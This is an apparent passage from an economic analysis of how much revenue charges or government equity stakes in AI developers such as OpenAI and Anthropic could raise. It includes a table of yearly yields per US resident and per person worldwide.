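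Chipmakers earn plenty, but AI developers do not yet make dependable profits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and another $40 billion in 2027.

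Anthropic's third quarter also shows how much depends on the definition of profit. Excluding stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, the company made a profit of about $2.6 billion, a margin of 15 percent. Counting everything, including an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, it had a net loss of $23.3 billion. A 1 percent charge on profit for that quarter would raise $26 million on the first measure and nothing on the second. The Cali Fund's alternative, 0.1 percent of revenue, would raise $17 million regardless of how profit is defined.

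Some of the gains are also reaching customers instead of shareholders. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Such price competition leaves less economic rent to tax.

AI is also partly mobile, unlike oil and nodules, which stay where they are, and gene sequences, which can go anywhere. A developer can copy a model to another country in hours and persuade many of its engineers to follow, but it can't move a finished data centre or take its customers along. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Once data centres are built, host governments will be in a stronger position to charge for their use, much as Norway raised its oil taxes after companies had built their platforms. Companies know this too, so if a government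 announces a heavy charge early, they may build the next data centre elsewhere.

### What one company could pay

OpenAI's finances illustrate the amounts involved. The company expects about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, according to Dina. In November it closed the first $11 billion of a funding round that values it at $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion it had first sought (Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026).

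The calculation applies four rates to those figures. Two are charges that already exist elsewhere, the Cali Fund's 0.1 percent of revenue and the seed treaty's 0.77 percent of sales. The others are the 5 percent stake that OpenAI has discussed giving the government and the 50 percent stake in Sanders's bill. It rests on these assumptions:

- The charges apply to all of OpenAI's sales, in every country.
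- Each stake pays out 5 percent of its value a year, and the company is worth as much after giving up the shares as before.
- Collecting and distributing the money costs nothing.
- The United States has 340 million residents, and the world has 8.2 billion people.

| | Yearly yield | Per US resident | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of revenue | $35 million | $0.10 | $0.004 |
| 0.77% of sales | $270 million | $0.79 | $0.03 |
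| 5% stake | $3.1 billion | $9.19 | $0.38 |
| 50% stake | $31.3 billion | $91.91 | $3.81 |

The last two columns are alternatives, since the same dollar can't go both to Americans alone and to everyone. The 50 percent stake would pay nearly 900 times as much as the Cali rate, mostly because Sanders asks for much more. A charge on revenue would have to be 8.9 percent to match the 5 percent stake and 89 percent to match the 50 percent stake.

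That last figure also shows how hard it would be to raise the cash. If the payout came from dividends, a stake of either size would require OpenAI to distribute $62.5 billion a year to all its shareholders, almost twice its revenue. The fund would have to sell shares instead, but Sanders's bill prohibits payouts that require share sales. A fund with a half stake would need to sell $31 billion of shares a year, while OpenAI is still struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round at the same valuation. Selling that many shares would probably push the price down. If the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, it would have about 60 percent of its original shares left after a decade, though these could be worth more than the original stake if the company grew.

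The charges on revenue would raise substantial sums now, but what counts as revenue is still open to dispute. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) reports estimates of OpenAI's annualised revenue around the end of September that range from $50 billion to $70 billion. The higher figure came from investors trying to make OpenAI's accounts comparable with Anthropic's. An earlier estimate had included income that OpenAI no longer received from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. At the seed treaty's rate, a $20 billion difference in revenue would change the annual payment by $154 million.

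OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. The 0.1 percent charge would then pay each American 31 cents a year, and the 0.77 percent charge $2.38.
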